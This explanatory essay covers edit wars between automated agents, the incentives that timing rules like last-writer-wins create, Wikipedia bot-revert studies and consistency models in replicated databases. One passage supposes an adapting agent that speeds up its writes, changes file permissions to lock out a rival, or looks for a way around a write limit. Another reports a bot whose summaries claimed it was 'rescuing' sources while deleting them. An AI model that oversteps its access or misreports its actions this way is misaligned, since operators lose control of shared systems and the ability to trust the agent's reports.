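# Edit wars between automated agents and the incentives that timing rules create

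## Shared pages, shared files and the rules that decide whose change stands

In an edit war, two or more parties keep undoing each other's changes to something they share. The term is most familiar from Wikipedia, where people who disagree about an article repeatedly restore their own versions. Automated programs can also get into edit wars. They now change encyclopedia articles, software files, server settings and prices, and several often work on the same item. Many systems settle the resulting disagreements by timing, keeping either the latest change or the first to arrive. Such rules are easy to run and understand, but they reward speed or persistence whether or not the change is any good.

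Most of the problem appears in a small case where two automated programs manage one field in a shared configuration file, such as the number of seconds a server waits before dropping a connection. The A-agent is instructed to keep the field at A, and the B-agent is instructed to keep it at B. Different people wrote the instructions without knowing of each other, and nothing in the system specifies which value is correct.

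Suppose the latest change stands. Each agent checks the file once a minute, the A-agent on the minute and the B-agent twenty seconds later. The A-agent finds B and changes it to A, which stands for twenty seconds until the B-agent changes it back. B then stands for forty seconds. Both agents are working as their authors intended, but the field changes 2,880 times a day. The server runs on A for a third of the time and on B for the other two thirds, solely because of when each agent checks the file.

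Suppose instead that the first agent to claim the field keeps it, and the system refuses changes from anyone else. If the A-agent starts at nine o'clock and the B-agent starts one second later, the field is set to A and stays there. This rule leads to far fewer changes, but A wins only because it started one second earlier. If the programs had started in the other order, the server would have run on B indefinitely.

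Or suppose someone has named the B-agent as the owner of the field. The system then rejects the A-agent's change no matter when or how often it is submitted, so the A-agent gains nothing by hurrying or repeating itself. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, has a rule of roughly this type. Its *Server-Side Apply* documentation describes a record of which programs manage each field, which the system uses to detect conflicts. The drawback is that a person has to choose the owner beforehand and may choose badly.

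### Agents, writes and settlement rules

An agent is a program that observes, decides and acts repeatedly without a person approving each step. A bot is an agent that follows fixed, hand-written rules. Wikipedia's editing bots fit this definition, and Wikipedia's bot policy assumes that a bot needs no further human decisions once someone has launched it. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) uses the word more broadly, for any persistent, autonomous and reactive program, which would include nearly every agent. The narrower meaning is more useful for studying disagreements, because a program that follows fixed rules cannot change tactics when it keeps losing.

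A language-model agent makes its decisions with a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. The model issues tool calls, which are commands to open a file, edit a page or restart a server. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes these calls as the agent's only way to observe or change anything outside its own session. Some agents are neither bots nor language-model agents. For example, a pricing program that learns from past sales follows no fixed script and may not use a language model.

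Shared state is anything that several agents can read and change, such as a page, file, server, price list or queue. A write is an action that changes shared state, and a read only observes it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Position*. Sending a message to another agent is therefore a write, since it changes that agent's mailbox. A model's reasoning is neither a read nor a write. It can last seconds or minutes, while the tool call that follows typically finishes in milliseconds, and other agents can write while the model is reasoning.

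When that happens, the agent is working from a stale read, an observation that another agent's write has since made false. Lyu and colleagues explain that this matters so much for language-model agents because whatever a read returns stays unchanged in the agent's running record of the session. If the A-agent read the field as A ten minutes ago, it will keep reasoning from A until it reads the field again or something notifies it of the change.

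They also distinguish two kinds of write. A blind write sets a value without depending on what was there before, such as setting the field to A. A read-modify-write builds on the existing value, such as adding a line to the end of a list. Repeating a blind write is harmless, but repeating an addition leaves the list with two new lines instead of one. The two-agent case consists entirely of blind writes, so neither agent strictly needs to read the field. The A-agent could do its job rather well by writing A every ten seconds without checking the current value.

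A revert is a write that restores an earlier version and so undoes another's change, whether or not it uses an undo button. Wikipedia's *Help:Reverting* counts any edit that in effect returns all or part of a page to a previous version, even if it restores only one passage and leaves other people's contributions alone. An agent can therefore revert without being programmed to recognize a revert. In the two-agent case, every write of A over B after the first exchange restores an earlier version, although the A-agent's code may only instruct it to set the field to A.

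A settlement rule is any rule that decides which of several incompatible writes stands. A timing rule is a settlement rule that depends only on when agents acted. The two main timing rules are last-writer-wins, under which the latest write stands, and first-arrival, under which the earliest request gets the resource. Naming an owner is also a settlement rule, but it doesn't depend on timing.

### The rule that nobody chose

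Every system with shared state has a settlement rule, even if its designers never thought about one. After the A-agent and the B-agent have both written to a field, the next program to read it will get some result, and the rule is whatever determines that result. A system that refuses both writes still has a rule, which is that the old value stands. If the system keeps both versions, whoever uses the file next has to decide between them.

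POSIX is the standard that defines how programs on Unix-like systems read and write files. Under its definition of the write operation, in The Open Group's *pwrite, write*, any later successful write to the same position in a file overwrites what was there, a rule known as last-writer-wins. The standard leaves the behaviour of simultaneous writes largely undefined and includes the advice that "Applications should use some form of concurrency control", which means any method for keeping simultaneous users of the same data from damaging each other's work. If the application's author doesn't add one, the file system's default decides whose change stands.

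Keeping the most recent write is a sensible default for a file with one author. If I save a document at three o'clock and again at four, I almost certainly want the four o'clock version, because I had seen the earlier one and decided to change it. That reasoning doesn't hold when a second writer has a different instruction. The B-agent's write is twenty seconds newer than the A-agent's, but that is no evidence that B is the right value.

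Software for running teams of language-model agents mostly leaves last-writer-wins in place as the default. *S-Bus* (2026), a paper on coordinating such agents, reviews three popular frameworks (LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI). They route shared information in different ways, but none has a rule about which agent owns a piece of shared state. Conflicts come to light afterwards, if at all, through the agents' own reports or later checks. A team that builds on one of these frameworks and lets its agents edit the same files has therefore adopted last-writer-wins, probably without discussing it.

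### What a timing rule rewards

A timing rule can reward three kinds of behaviour.

- Racing is acting early in order to be first: the B-agent claims the field the instant the file exists, before checking what the field is for.
- Persisting is coming back after a loss: the A-agent restores A every minute for as long as it runs.
- Overwriting is replacing what is there without weighing it: the B-agent saves B over any value it finds, including one that somebody set on purpose a second earlier.

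Persisting and overwriting often happen together, but either can happen without the other. An agent that requests a locked file every few seconds until the lock opens is persisting, but it hasn't overwritten anything. A script that saves its own version once and then exits has overwritten without persisting.

Strimzi, an open-source project that runs the messaging system Apache Kafka on Kubernetes, documents a program that first tries to apply its settings without force (Strimzi, 2026). If this conflicts with another program's claim to a field, it logs the error and tries again with force, which overwrites the other program's change. It then adds a log entry so that users can see what happened. The purpose is to bring the fields it manages back to their intended values every time. An operator who installed the software to keep those settings correct would probably want it to work this way,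 but it shows how an ownership rule can weaken in practice. If every program may use force, and every program does, the latest change stands regardless of which program is recorded as the owner.

In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, an agent's best response is the course of action that best achieves its goal, given what the other agents are doing. If the B-agent restores its value once an hour and the A-agent loses nothing by checking the file, the A-agent's best response under last-writer-wins is to check constantly and put A back at once.

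An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, called such a set "self-countering" and proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one if players may choose among their options at random.

An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Suppose again that checking uses no computing time and that each agent's only goal is to keep the field at its own value for as long as possible. If both check constantly, neither can gain by slowing down, because that only gives the other's value more time. Constant checking is therefore an equilibrium, and the field switches between A and B as fast as the machines allow. Holding either value steady would be better for the server. If checking does use computing time, the calculation changes, because at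 some point another second of A is no longer worth the computing time.

A program can benefit from the rule without understanding it. If one bot checks every ten seconds and its rival checks every minute, the first bot's version will stay in place longer, even if its author picked ten seconds for an unrelated reason. This advantage starts to change behaviour when an agent learns from it, an agent reasons about why its writes keep disappearing, or a person notices that the setting keeps reverting and shortens the interval by hand.

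### Three explanations for the same log

Suppose an administrator finds this record of changes to the field.

| Time | Account | Field after the write |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | agent-17 | A |
| 09:01 | agent-42 | B |
| 09:02 | agent-17 | A |
| 09:03 | agent-42 | B |

It looks like an edit war and may be one, but at least three situations could have produced it, and they call for different remedies.

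The back-and-forth in the log could be an accident between agents that don't disagree. Suppose agent-17 is the A-agent, while agent-42 has no instruction about this field and is only updating a list further down the file. Agent-42 copied the file when the field happened to be B, and it saves the whole copy every time it updates the list, which puts B back. Programmers call this a lost update, meaning that one agent's write is silently erased by another agent that hadn't seen it. Yang and colleagues give a similar example in which two agents start from the same version of a file and improve different functions, and whichever saves second erases the other's work. That example involves a single loss, whereas the pattern in the log requires repeated losses, which will happen if agent-42 never refreshes its copy. Showing agent-42 the current file before each save, or letting it save only its own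 lines, would prevent this.

The same log could come from two fixed programs, each with a different value written into its code. Here agent-42 is the B-agent. Fresh reads don't help, because each program writes again when it finds the other's value. In a post on how to use its field-ownership system, Kubernetes (2022) advises that controllers, the programs that keep parts of a cluster in a prescribed condition, should probably force their changes through when there is a conflict, because "your controller probably doesn't know what to do" when another program has set a different value. That is reasonable advice for a single controller, but two controllers that follow it with different values for the same field can go on overwriting each other until a person changes one of them.

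The last possibility is a disagreement between agents that adapt to the rule. At 09:03 they look the same as the fixed programs. By 09:30 the A-agent may have started checking every five seconds, or changed the file's permissions so the B-agent can't write to it. It may also have sent the B-agent a message proposing a compromise, or given up and reported the problem to a person. Adaptation can make an edit war worse or end it, and a reader can't tell which from the first four lines of a log.

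*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies these cases a little differently. It uses "miscoordination" for agents that fail to cooperate although they have the same goal, and "conflict" for agents that fail to cooperate because their goals differ. The stale copy is close to miscoordination, though agents with separate, compatible tasks don't quite share a goal. Both kinds of disagreement over the field are conflict. The paper lists adaptation separately as a risk factor, because systems that adjust to one another can produce feedback loops and become hard to predict, whatever their goals. That seems right, but a study of timing rules should also distinguish fixed agents from adapting ones, because a fixed program will behave the same way under a bad rule for years, while an adapting agent may learn what the rule rewards and do more of it.

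An agent can be fixed or adaptive whether or not it contains a language model. A language-model agent told to "set the field to B every minute" behaves as a fixed program if it does just that, while a learning program with no language model can adapt. Reacting to conflict doesn't prove that an agent is adaptive either, since Strimzi's developers wrote its switch to force in advance.

The administrator can find out more by reading the agents' instructions, if they are available, or by testing how the agents respond to new rules. If the alternation stops once both agents must re-read the file and save only the lines they mean to change, it was an accident. If it continues, the administrator could limit each agent to one write an hour. Fixed programs would behave the same way, only more slowly, while adapting agents might start timing their writes or look for a way around the limit. The test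 is imperfect because people adapt on behalf of their programs, and two bots whose owners keep shortening the intervals will leave much the same log as two agents that learned to do it themselves.

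## What counts as an edit war between bots: the evidence from Wikipedia

Every Wikipedia article has a public history that lists each change, when it was made, and which account made it. Bots made many of these changes, so the histories are a good place to check how often automated agents get into edit wars. In 2017, two teams studied this using the same kind of data and reached nearly opposite conclusions. One reported that bots undo each other's edits for years, and the other that almost all of these reverts are routine maintenance. The second team was mostly right, but its lowest estimate of real conflict depends on a filter that drops about half of the reverts it had labelled as bot fights on English Wikipedia.

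### Counting reverts

In a February 2017 article in *PLOS ONE*, Tsvetkova and colleagues analysed 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They measured disagreement by counting reverts, because a computer can detect them in any language. For every version of every article, they calculated a hash, a short code that is the same whenever the text is the same. If an old code reappeared, somebody had restored an old version, and the team counted the revert against whoever had made the first change after that version. They confirmed 1,549 bot accounts, matched each one to its human owner, and left out vandals, defined as people whose edits had all been reverted by someone else.

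Their figures for English Wikipedia look like this:

| | Bots reverting bots | People reverting people |
|---|---|---|
| Average reverts per editor | 105 | 3 |
| Reverts as a share of edits | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| Pairs with at least one answered revert | 46% | 9% |

The 105 is less striking beside the row below it, because bots make vastly more edits than people do and so have more chances to undo something. Per edit, reverts between English bots were roughly 40 times rarer than reverts between people. Tsvetkova and colleagues wrote that the higher count "does not mean that bots fight more than humans". They gave the same warning about differences between languages. Portuguese bots averaged 185 reverts of other bots and German bots only 24, but Portuguese bots also edited more, and the gap disappears after adjusting for that.

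The third row supports their more interesting claim, which is that bots answer each other's reverts while people mostly don't. To study this they drew a line for each pair of editors. The line starts at zero, rises by one whenever the first editor reverts the second, and falls by one whenever the second reverts the first. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the numbers of reverts each editor made, three measures describe the line:

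- Latency is the average logarithm of the time between successive reverts, so a slow exchange has high latency.
- Imbalance is |*r*₁ − *r*₂| / (*r*₁ + *r*₂). It is 0 if both made the same number of reverts and 1 if only one of them made any.
- Reciprocity is the number of times the turn passed from one editor to the other, divided by the most times it could have passed, *r*₁ + *r*₂ − 1.

Suppose two bots take turns and make four reverts in all. Imbalance is 0 and reciprocity is 3/3, or 1. If one bot instead makes both of its reverts before the other makes any, imbalance is still 0, but reciprocity falls to 1/3.

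Successive reverts by bots typically came about a month apart, while those by people clustered around two minutes, a day and a year. "Even Good Bots Fight: The Case of Wikipedia" attributes the difference to the fact that bots crawl through articles in order and have to space out their edits, whereas people can watch a few favourite pages and react at once.

Bot pairs were also more balanced than human pairs, though the difference was less clear in English than in most other editions. The team sorted pairs with more than five reverts into four groups. In English, 52% of bot pairs fell into the two balanced groups, against 42% of human pairs, but the "well balanced" group held 12% of bot pairs and 23% of human pairs. The gap was wider in every other edition except German. One of the team's two checks suggested that the data don't fall into groups well, and the team said it used the groups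 only for comparison.

"Even Good Bots Fight" concluded that bots interact "as unpredictably and as inefficiently as the humans", probably because owners launch their bots separately, without a formal way to coordinate. It also reported that most of the reverts came from bots that maintained interwiki links, the links from an article to its counterparts in other languages. In 2013 those links began moving to Wikidata, a database that all the editions share, and the researchers believed the move had ended the conflict they had measured.

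A bigger problem is that the line for each pair adds up reverts from every page the two bots ever touched. A news story reposted by Columbia Engineering described one of the "most intense battles" in the data, between Xqbot and DarknessBot. Over 2009 and 2010, Xqbot undid more than 2,000 of DarknessBot's edits and DarknessBot undid more than 1,700 of Xqbot's, across 3,629 articles. That is about one revert per article, so on a typical page one bot reverted the other once and was not reverted back.

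### Looking at what the bots were doing

In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the study with more context. Both had taken part in Wikipedia for over ten years, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts it. They therefore knew how to read the logs, but they also had some stake in the result. They published their code and samples of their data so that others could check the work.

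One dataset from seven language editions of Wikipedia contains 924,945 reverts of one bot by another, up to the end of 2016. About 39% were outside articles, and many of those plainly had nothing to do with conflict. For example, 54,946 were on a single English page where bots and people report suspected vandals to administrators. One bot adds a report, an administrator deals with it, and another bot removes it. Removing a report can restore the page's earlier text exactly, so it counts as a revert even though the second bot is only clearing a report that has been dealt with.

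That left 561,936 reverts in articles. The median time between an edit and its revert was 62 days overall and 138 days on the English Wikipedia. Geiger and Halfaker took such long delays as a sign that the bots were not in conflict, since a revert five minutes after an edit is more likely to be part of a conflict than one five years later. That inference is reasonable for people but weaker for bots, because a bot that visits a page every two months can take up to two months to undo an edit, even if its code directly contradicts another bot's.

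Their count of reverts by each pair of bots on each page is more convincing. In 528,104 cases (94%), the other bot never reverted back on that page. Another 25,528 reverts (4.5%) belonged to exchanges with one revert on each side, and only 8,304 (1.48%) belonged to exchanges of more than two reverts. This is compatible with the first study's finding that 46% of English bot pairs had reverted each other, because two bots that meet on thousands of pages will probably each revert the other somewhere, even if neither does so twice on the same page.

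The two researchers used edit summaries, the short notes that editors attach to their changes, to find out what the reverts were for. English Wikipedia requires bots to leave informative summaries. The researchers wrote over 60 text patterns to recognise particular tasks, checked random samples of the matches by hand, and went back to whatever remained unclassified. Two tasks, fixing redirects and maintaining interwiki links, accounted for 95.8% of the article reverts.

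They then gave two estimates of real conflict. The cautious one counted every revert that they identified as part of a bot fight, that had the word "revert" in its summary, or that they could not classify. Together these came to 3.5%, which they rounded up to "no more than 4%". For their best estimate, they kept only reverts that came within 180 days of the original edit and belonged to a pair of bots that had reverted more than once on that page. This left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5%.

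The lower figure, 0.5%, is a fair estimate for back-and-forth exchanges but too low for every case in which bots worked against each other. On English Wikipedia, identified fights made up 1.39% of 244,793 article reverts, or about 3,400, but only 1,722 of these passed the filter. Some of the rest were rightly excluded. For example, one identified "fight" was a single clean-up of a malfunctioning bot's edits after an administrator had blocked it, with no sign of a reply.

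Housekeeping also adds to the total number of reverts, so the percentage that is real conflict depends partly on how much routine work the bots were doing. Bots on English Wikipedia reverted each other 13,512 times in articles in 2010 and 99,694 times in 2013, when the interwiki links moved. Still, real conflict is rare on any of these counts. Reverts between bots made up between 0.5% and 1% of all bot edits to articles, so if 0.5% of those reverts were real conflict, they accounted for about one bot edit in 20,000 to 40,000.

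### Cases that test the definition

The individual cases are more useful than the percentages for deciding what counts as an edit war. In each case, it helps to ask whether the bots had opposed instructions, whether they undid each other's edits on the same page, and who ended the conflict.

The largest case is the easiest to rule out as an edit war, because the bots' instructions did not conflict and the removals went only one way. In March 2013 a bot called Addbot removed 146,614 contributions that other bots had made to English Wikipedia. That exceeds the whole year's total for English articles, so many of the removals were presumably on other kinds of page. The contributions were interwiki links that dozens of bots had spent years maintaining, and Addbot deleted them in 20 days. It deleted a link only if Wikidata already held it, which made the copy on Wikipedia redundant. Its operator,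 Adam Shoreland, had asked for permission beforehand on English Wikipedia and in other editions, and there were no major objections. The run ended because the job was finished.

Xqbot and DarknessBot fixed double redirects. A redirect is a page that only forwards the reader to another page, and it becomes a double redirect when its destination also becomes a redirect. In February 2009 an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, adding spaces around the dash in the title. This left an older redirect leading to another redirect, and within five hours Xqbot had changed it to point directly to the new title. Seven months later a different editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot corrected the same redirect, restoring the exact text that Xqbot had replaced.

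This counts as a revert under the hash method. But the two bots were running the same publicly available code, and swapping them would not have changed the result. Any disagreement was between two people, about spaces around a dash. No one had to stop the bots, because they had no more edits to make until someone renamed the article again.

The case of RussBot and Cydebot is harder to classify. Both bots moved articles between categories. In August 2009, Wikipedians decided to rename the category "Super NES games" to "Super Nintendo Entertainment System games". An administrator posted an instruction for Cydebot to move the articles but forgot to remove a tag on the new category's page that made RussBot move articles back to the old one. Cydebot moved the articles, RussBot moved them back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer spotted the problem, removed the tag and suggested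 a safeguard to Cydebot's developer.

Geiger and Halfaker first discuss this case among those that are not conflicts, but later list it as a bot fight. The later label seems better to me if the question is what the bots were doing, since no category name could have satisfied both instructions while the tag was in place. It was so easy to fix because the people involved all agreed with each other.

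Mathbot and FrescoBot had conflicting instructions from the start. Mathbot maintained index pages of mathematicians and mathematical topics, and it wrote each link in a long form that gave the title as both the destination and the display text. FrescoBot shortened links in which the two were the same, which changed nothing readers could see. The exchange ran from April 2010 to October 2012 and included 41 reverts. It ended when someone raised the problem on a discussion page and a developer fixed it.

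This case closely resembles that of the A-agent and the B-agent with their configuration file. FrescoBot ran every month or two and Mathbot updated its lists daily, so FrescoBot's version lasted about a day at most and Mathbot's stood the rest of the time. Wikipedia displays the latest version of a page, which favoured the bot that returned more often. There is no sign that Mathbot's developer chose a daily schedule to win.

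While looking into this, the researchers found a more serious dispute over the same lists. Mathbot also linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list articles with similar titles. Wikipedia's guidelines discourage such links, and several other bots replaced them until Mathbot's next update put them back. In this case, the developers disagreed too. Mathbot's developer thought the links were useful to mathematics editors and wanted the other bots to make an exception. Dozens of participants argued for two months, writing 17,500 words, before they settled on separate lists for the editors' own use.

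The fastest exchange came from a bug in Cyberbot II, which was meant to add an archived copy wherever a reference led to a dead page. In July 2016 it began deleting part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, restored the text, and Cyberbot II deleted it again. On the article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, this produced 41 reverts in four days. (According to an earlier passage of the paper, each bot in the two longest exchanges reverted the other 41 times, which would double the count.) Across 15 pages the two bots reverted each other 396 times. After several Wikipedians complained, Cyberbot II's developer switched it off, fixed the bug and restarted it.

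### The definition that survives

An edit war is the repeated and reciprocated undoing of writes by agents whose instructions no single version can satisfy. The Wikipedia cases clarify two parts of this definition. The agents must undo each other's writes on the same item, or Xqbot and DarknessBot would qualify because of thousands of pages where they met only once. An agent's instructions must also include what its code actually does, since AnomieBOT's and Cyberbot II's developers wanted the same result but their programs made conflicting edits for four days.

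A simple way to apply the definition is to ask whether the bots would keep reverting each other if everyone else stopped editing. Xqbot and DarknessBot would stop, since no one would be renaming articles. So would the bots that add a notice when an administrator locks a page and remove it when the lock expires, even though a frequently locked page can build up a long chain of reverts. Mathbot and FrescoBot would have continued for as long as both programs ran, as would AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II. RussBot and Cydebot would have continued until somebody removed the tag.

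Whether bots are in an edit war does not depend on the harm done or on how their owners feel. Mathbot and FrescoBot were in an edit war over something no reader could see. Addbot's deletion was not part of an edit war, even though it was enormous.

Neither study could apply this test directly, and their methods have different gaps. Tsvetkova and colleagues mixed pages together. They also had no information about why a bot made an edit, so they couldn't tell a bot cleaning up after a renamed article from one contradicting another bot. Geiger and Halfaker relied on summaries that describe what a developer meant the bot to do, which may not match what it did. Cyberbot II, for example, kept reporting that it was "rescuing" sources while it deleted them. Their filter also looks for two bots that repeatedly revert each other, so it could miss a dispute in which several bots take turns reverting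 one bot, as in the argument over Mathbot's links. Geiger and Halfaker knew English Wikipedia best and warned that they had probably missed fights in other languages.

Both teams counted only reverts that restored a whole page exactly. Suppose FrescoBot shortens a link, a person adds a name elsewhere on the page, and Mathbot then restores the long link. The page now differs from every earlier version, so the hash method doesn't detect the revert. This could hide many reverts on busy pages, and Geiger and Halfaker acknowledged that counting partial reverts might change the proportions. I doubt it would overturn their main result, since 95.8% of the reverts they counted were routine, but nobody has measured the effect.

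### What later work adds

Two researchers from the first study have since returned to the subject, and their accounts differ slightly. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) largely accepts the criticism. It describes back-and-forth reverts between bots as accidental encounters that rarely show direct conflict and are usually either routine maintenance or the result of disputes between the bots' owners.

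*Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (Yasseri, 2024), a handbook chapter, stays closer to the original interpretation. It attributes reverts between bots mainly to differing guidelines and instructions, and reports that some pairs reverted each other for years without anyone noticing. It also puts the rate of reverts between bots seven times higher in Portuguese than in German. This roughly matches the ratio of 185 to 24 in the original study, which attributed the gap to Portuguese bots making more edits. Per edit, the rates in the original tables are 0.6% for Portuguese and 0.4% for German.

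Neither publication has new data on how often bots conflict. A question raised in the first study, whether the interwiki bots' conflicts continued on Wikidata, still seems to be open. It is worth answering because bots from every language edition write to the same entries there.

### Approval, speed limits and the operator's duties

Real bot wars are rare on Wikipedia partly because people settle many disagreements before a bot starts. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, the operator has to show that the task is harmless, useful and supported by consensus. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced volunteers, reviews the request in public and usually allows a short supervised trial before deciding. Approval covers a particular task, and a completely new one usually needs another request. Addbot's removal of interwiki links, for example, was the 32nd task Shoreland had applied for.

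Bot approval is a way to settle conflicts that doesn't depend on timing, but it applies to tasks rather than individual writes. When two approved bots edit the same page, the latest version still stands. A reviewer can reject a bot whose purpose contradicts an existing guideline, but can hardly foresee every other bot it will encounter or a bug that appears later. Administrators can block a bot that runs without approval, as Gizmodo reported they did in 2026 with TomWikiAssist, a language-model agent.

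The policy also limits speed. A bot should normally make no more than twenty edits a minute, and tasks that aren't urgent should run more slowly, so that people can review the edits if necessary. The limit applies to everything the bot does across the encyclopedia. It reduces the damage from a malfunction but does little to stop two bots from reverting each other on one page. Mathbot and FrescoBot needed two and a half years to make their 41 reverts, and even AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II averaged only about ten a day on their worst page. (The three-revert rule, which limits reverts to a single page, is a different kind of measure.)

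Bot operators do most of the work of ending a bot war. Each bot's page must identify its operator, who must answer questions about the bot and repair any damage it causes. If an operator doesn't respond, an administrator can block the bot. Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every case of apparent conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found. That is encouraging, but they could best reconstruct the cases that people had discussed, and they left 962 of the reverts that passed their filter unclassified.

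Somebody has to notice a conflict between bots, and Wikipedia makes this harder by hiding most bot edits. In *The Lives of Bots* (2018), an essay first published in 2011, Geiger explains that edits by accounts with the bot flag don't appear in the lists of recent changes that editors review. This spares editors from looking through thousands of routine corrections, but it also means that two bots can undo each other with few people watching. Missing references are easy to spot in an article, which may be why Cyberbot II's bug lasted only days. The links that Mathbot and FrescoBot kept rewriting looked the same to readers in either form, and that exchange lasted two and a half years.

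## What "last" means when several machines write at once

Wikipedia keeps a single history for each article, so anyone can see which edit came last. Many databases have no such history. They keep copies of the same data on several machines, often in different cities, so that the service keeps running if one location fails. Each machine may accept writes while it is disconnected from the others. Two machines can then hold different values for the same field, and applying last-writer-wins requires a definition of "last".

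Computer scientists have worked on concurrent writes since the 1970s. Some of their methods prevent writes from being lost by accident, and some can detect when two machines wrote without having read each other's changes. None of them can determine which of two conflicting values a field should hold.

### How a write gets lost

Suppose a file lists the services that a server restarts every night. It currently contains only "db". One agent must add "mail" to the list and another must add "web". Each reads the list, adds its entry and saves the result.

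| Step | Mail agent | Web agent | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads "db" | | db |
| 2 | | reads "db" | db |
| 3 | writes "db, mail" | | db, mail |
| 4 | | writes "db, web" | db, web |

The web agent's read was accurate at step 2 and became stale at step 3. Its write at step 4 erased "mail", which is a lost update. The agents did not disagree, since a list with all three entries would have satisfied both.

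Antithesis' *A distributed systems reliability glossary* defines "stale read" more narrowly, as a read that begins after a write has finished but returns the older value. By that definition the table contains no stale read, because the value was current when the web agent read it. The broader meaning is more useful for agents that deliberate for minutes, because they can act on old information even when the database answers every request correctly.

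### Three consistency models

A consistency model is the set of histories a system is allowed to produce. A history records who did what and when each operation began and ended.

A system is linearizable if every operation appears to happen at a single instant, in an order that agrees with real time. Jepsen, a project that tests databases, says that an operation that finishes before another begins must also take effect before it. Suppose the field holds A, and a write of B runs from 09:00:00 to 09:00:02. A read at 09:00:01 may return either value, because it overlaps with the write. A read at 09:00:03 must return B, unless another write has changed the field.

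Linearizability doesn't rule out the lost update in the table. If each read and each write counts as a separate operation, both reads returned the current list and both writes took effect in order. Preventing the loss requires a model of groups of operations, called transactions. A system is serializable if its transactions produce the same result as running them one after another in some order. If each agent's read and write form one transaction, serializability forbids the history in the table, because whichever agent ran second would have read the other's entry and the list would have ended with all three entries.

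A serializable system, by contrast, may return A at 09:00:03. Bailis, in *Linearizability versus Serializability*, describes the order of transactions as arbitrary, so the system can place the read before the write even though the read happened later. According to Jepsen's *Serializability*, a database could satisfy the definition by answering every read as if nobody had ever written anything, though most real databases don't do this.

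Eventual consistency is a much weaker guarantee. Shapiro and Kemme's *Eventual Consistency* (2016) defines it as requiring all copies of an object to reach the same final value if no new updates arrive. One copy may return A and another B for an hour while agents keep writing, but once the writes stop and the machines have exchanged all their messages, the copies must eventually match. In All Things Distributed's *Eventually Consistent* (2007), Werner Vogels of Amazon gives a slightly stronger version, in which every read eventually returns "the last updated value". That wording assumes that one of the updates was last, which still needs explaining.

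All three models permit an edit war. If the A-agent and the B-agent take turns, and each reads the field before changing it, the resulting history of A, B, A, B is both linearizable and serializable. Eventual consistency guarantees agreement only after the writes stop, which doesn't happen while the edit war continues.

### The last-writer-wins algorithm

Replicated databases still use a method close to the one that Johnson and Thomas (1975), in *The Maintenance of Duplicate Databases*, proposed for the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Several sites needed their own copy of a database of user accounts, and any site could change it. Each change carried a timestamp (*T*, *D*), where *T* was the time and *D* identified the site that made the change. One timestamp counts as more recent than another under this rule:

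(*T*₁, *D*₁) > (*T*₂, *D*₂) if *T*₁ > *T*₂, or if *T*₁ = *T*₂ and *D*₁ > *D*₂

When a change arrives, the site compares the change's timestamp with the stored value's and keeps the newer value. Suppose site 1 sets a field to A at 09:00:05 and site 2 sets it to B at 09:00:07. A third site that receives A first will replace it with B when B arrives, while a fourth that receives B first will discard A. Both end with B, so their copies agree even though the changes arrived in different orders.

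Johnson and Thomas allowed only blind writes, since changes computed from the old value would have required the sites to coordinate. If a site simply removed a deleted entry, an older write that arrived late would create it again, so the site had to keep a marker of the deletion, now called a tombstone.

The rule for ties has to be the same everywhere, but it can be arbitrary. Johnson and Thomas ranked the sites. The database Cassandra instead keeps whichever value sorts higher, as Kyle Kingsbury of Jepsen explained on his blog, aphyr. Under this rule, B would win every tie in the two-agent case because it comes after A in the alphabet.

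Cassandra applies this rule to each field separately, which can produce a combination that no client wrote. In Kingsbury's example, one client writes the pair (1, −1) and another writes (2, −2) with the same timestamp. The database keeps the 2 from one pair and the −1 from the other. He expected about five rows in a million to be corrupted under his test conditions, but found about one in 200. Some part of the software was reading the time only to the millisecond and adding three zeros, so ties were far more common than they would have been with true microsecond timestamps.

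### A clock that runs two seconds fast

In this algorithm, the "last" write is the one with the highest timestamp, and a timestamp is only as accurate as the clock that produced it. Suppose the A-agent's clock runs two seconds fast and the B-agent's clock is correct.

| True time | What happens | Timestamp | Value the copies keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | The A-agent writes A | 09:00:02 | A |
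| 09:00:01 | The B-agent reads A and writes B | 09:00:01 | A |

The B-agent acted later and had seen the A-agent's value, but its write has the lower timestamp, so every copy discards it. The database may still report success to the B-agent. More generally, if one clock is *s* seconds ahead and the other agent writes *g* seconds later, the later write loses whenever *g* is less than *s*. The A-agent could keep B out indefinitely by writing A once a second, without anyone intending it.

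Johnson and Thomas described this problem in their conclusion and noted that better clocks could make it rare but never impossible. Clocks have improved, but DataStax's *Query timestamps in Cassandra drivers* still puts the drift between machines at tens of milliseconds to seconds, even with synchronization software. In *The trouble with timestamps*, on aphyr, Kingsbury pointed out that computers handle a leap second by repeating or skipping a second, so even on a single machine, a write made just after the leap second can get a lower timestamp than one made just before it.

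Accurate clocks aren't enough to prevent lost writes either. In a September 2013 Jepsen test of Cassandra 2.0.0, Kingsbury had clients change one field repeatedly, with synchronized clocks and a lock to keep them from writing simultaneously. The database confirmed 1,009 of 2,000 attempted writes, then lost 285 (28%) of those it had confirmed. He attributed the losses to writes that seemed to have failed but took effect later and overwrote newer ones. A reader of his post suspected repeated timestamps instead. Kingsbury also reported losses of 30% to 70% in tests of Riak, another database, using last-writer-wins.

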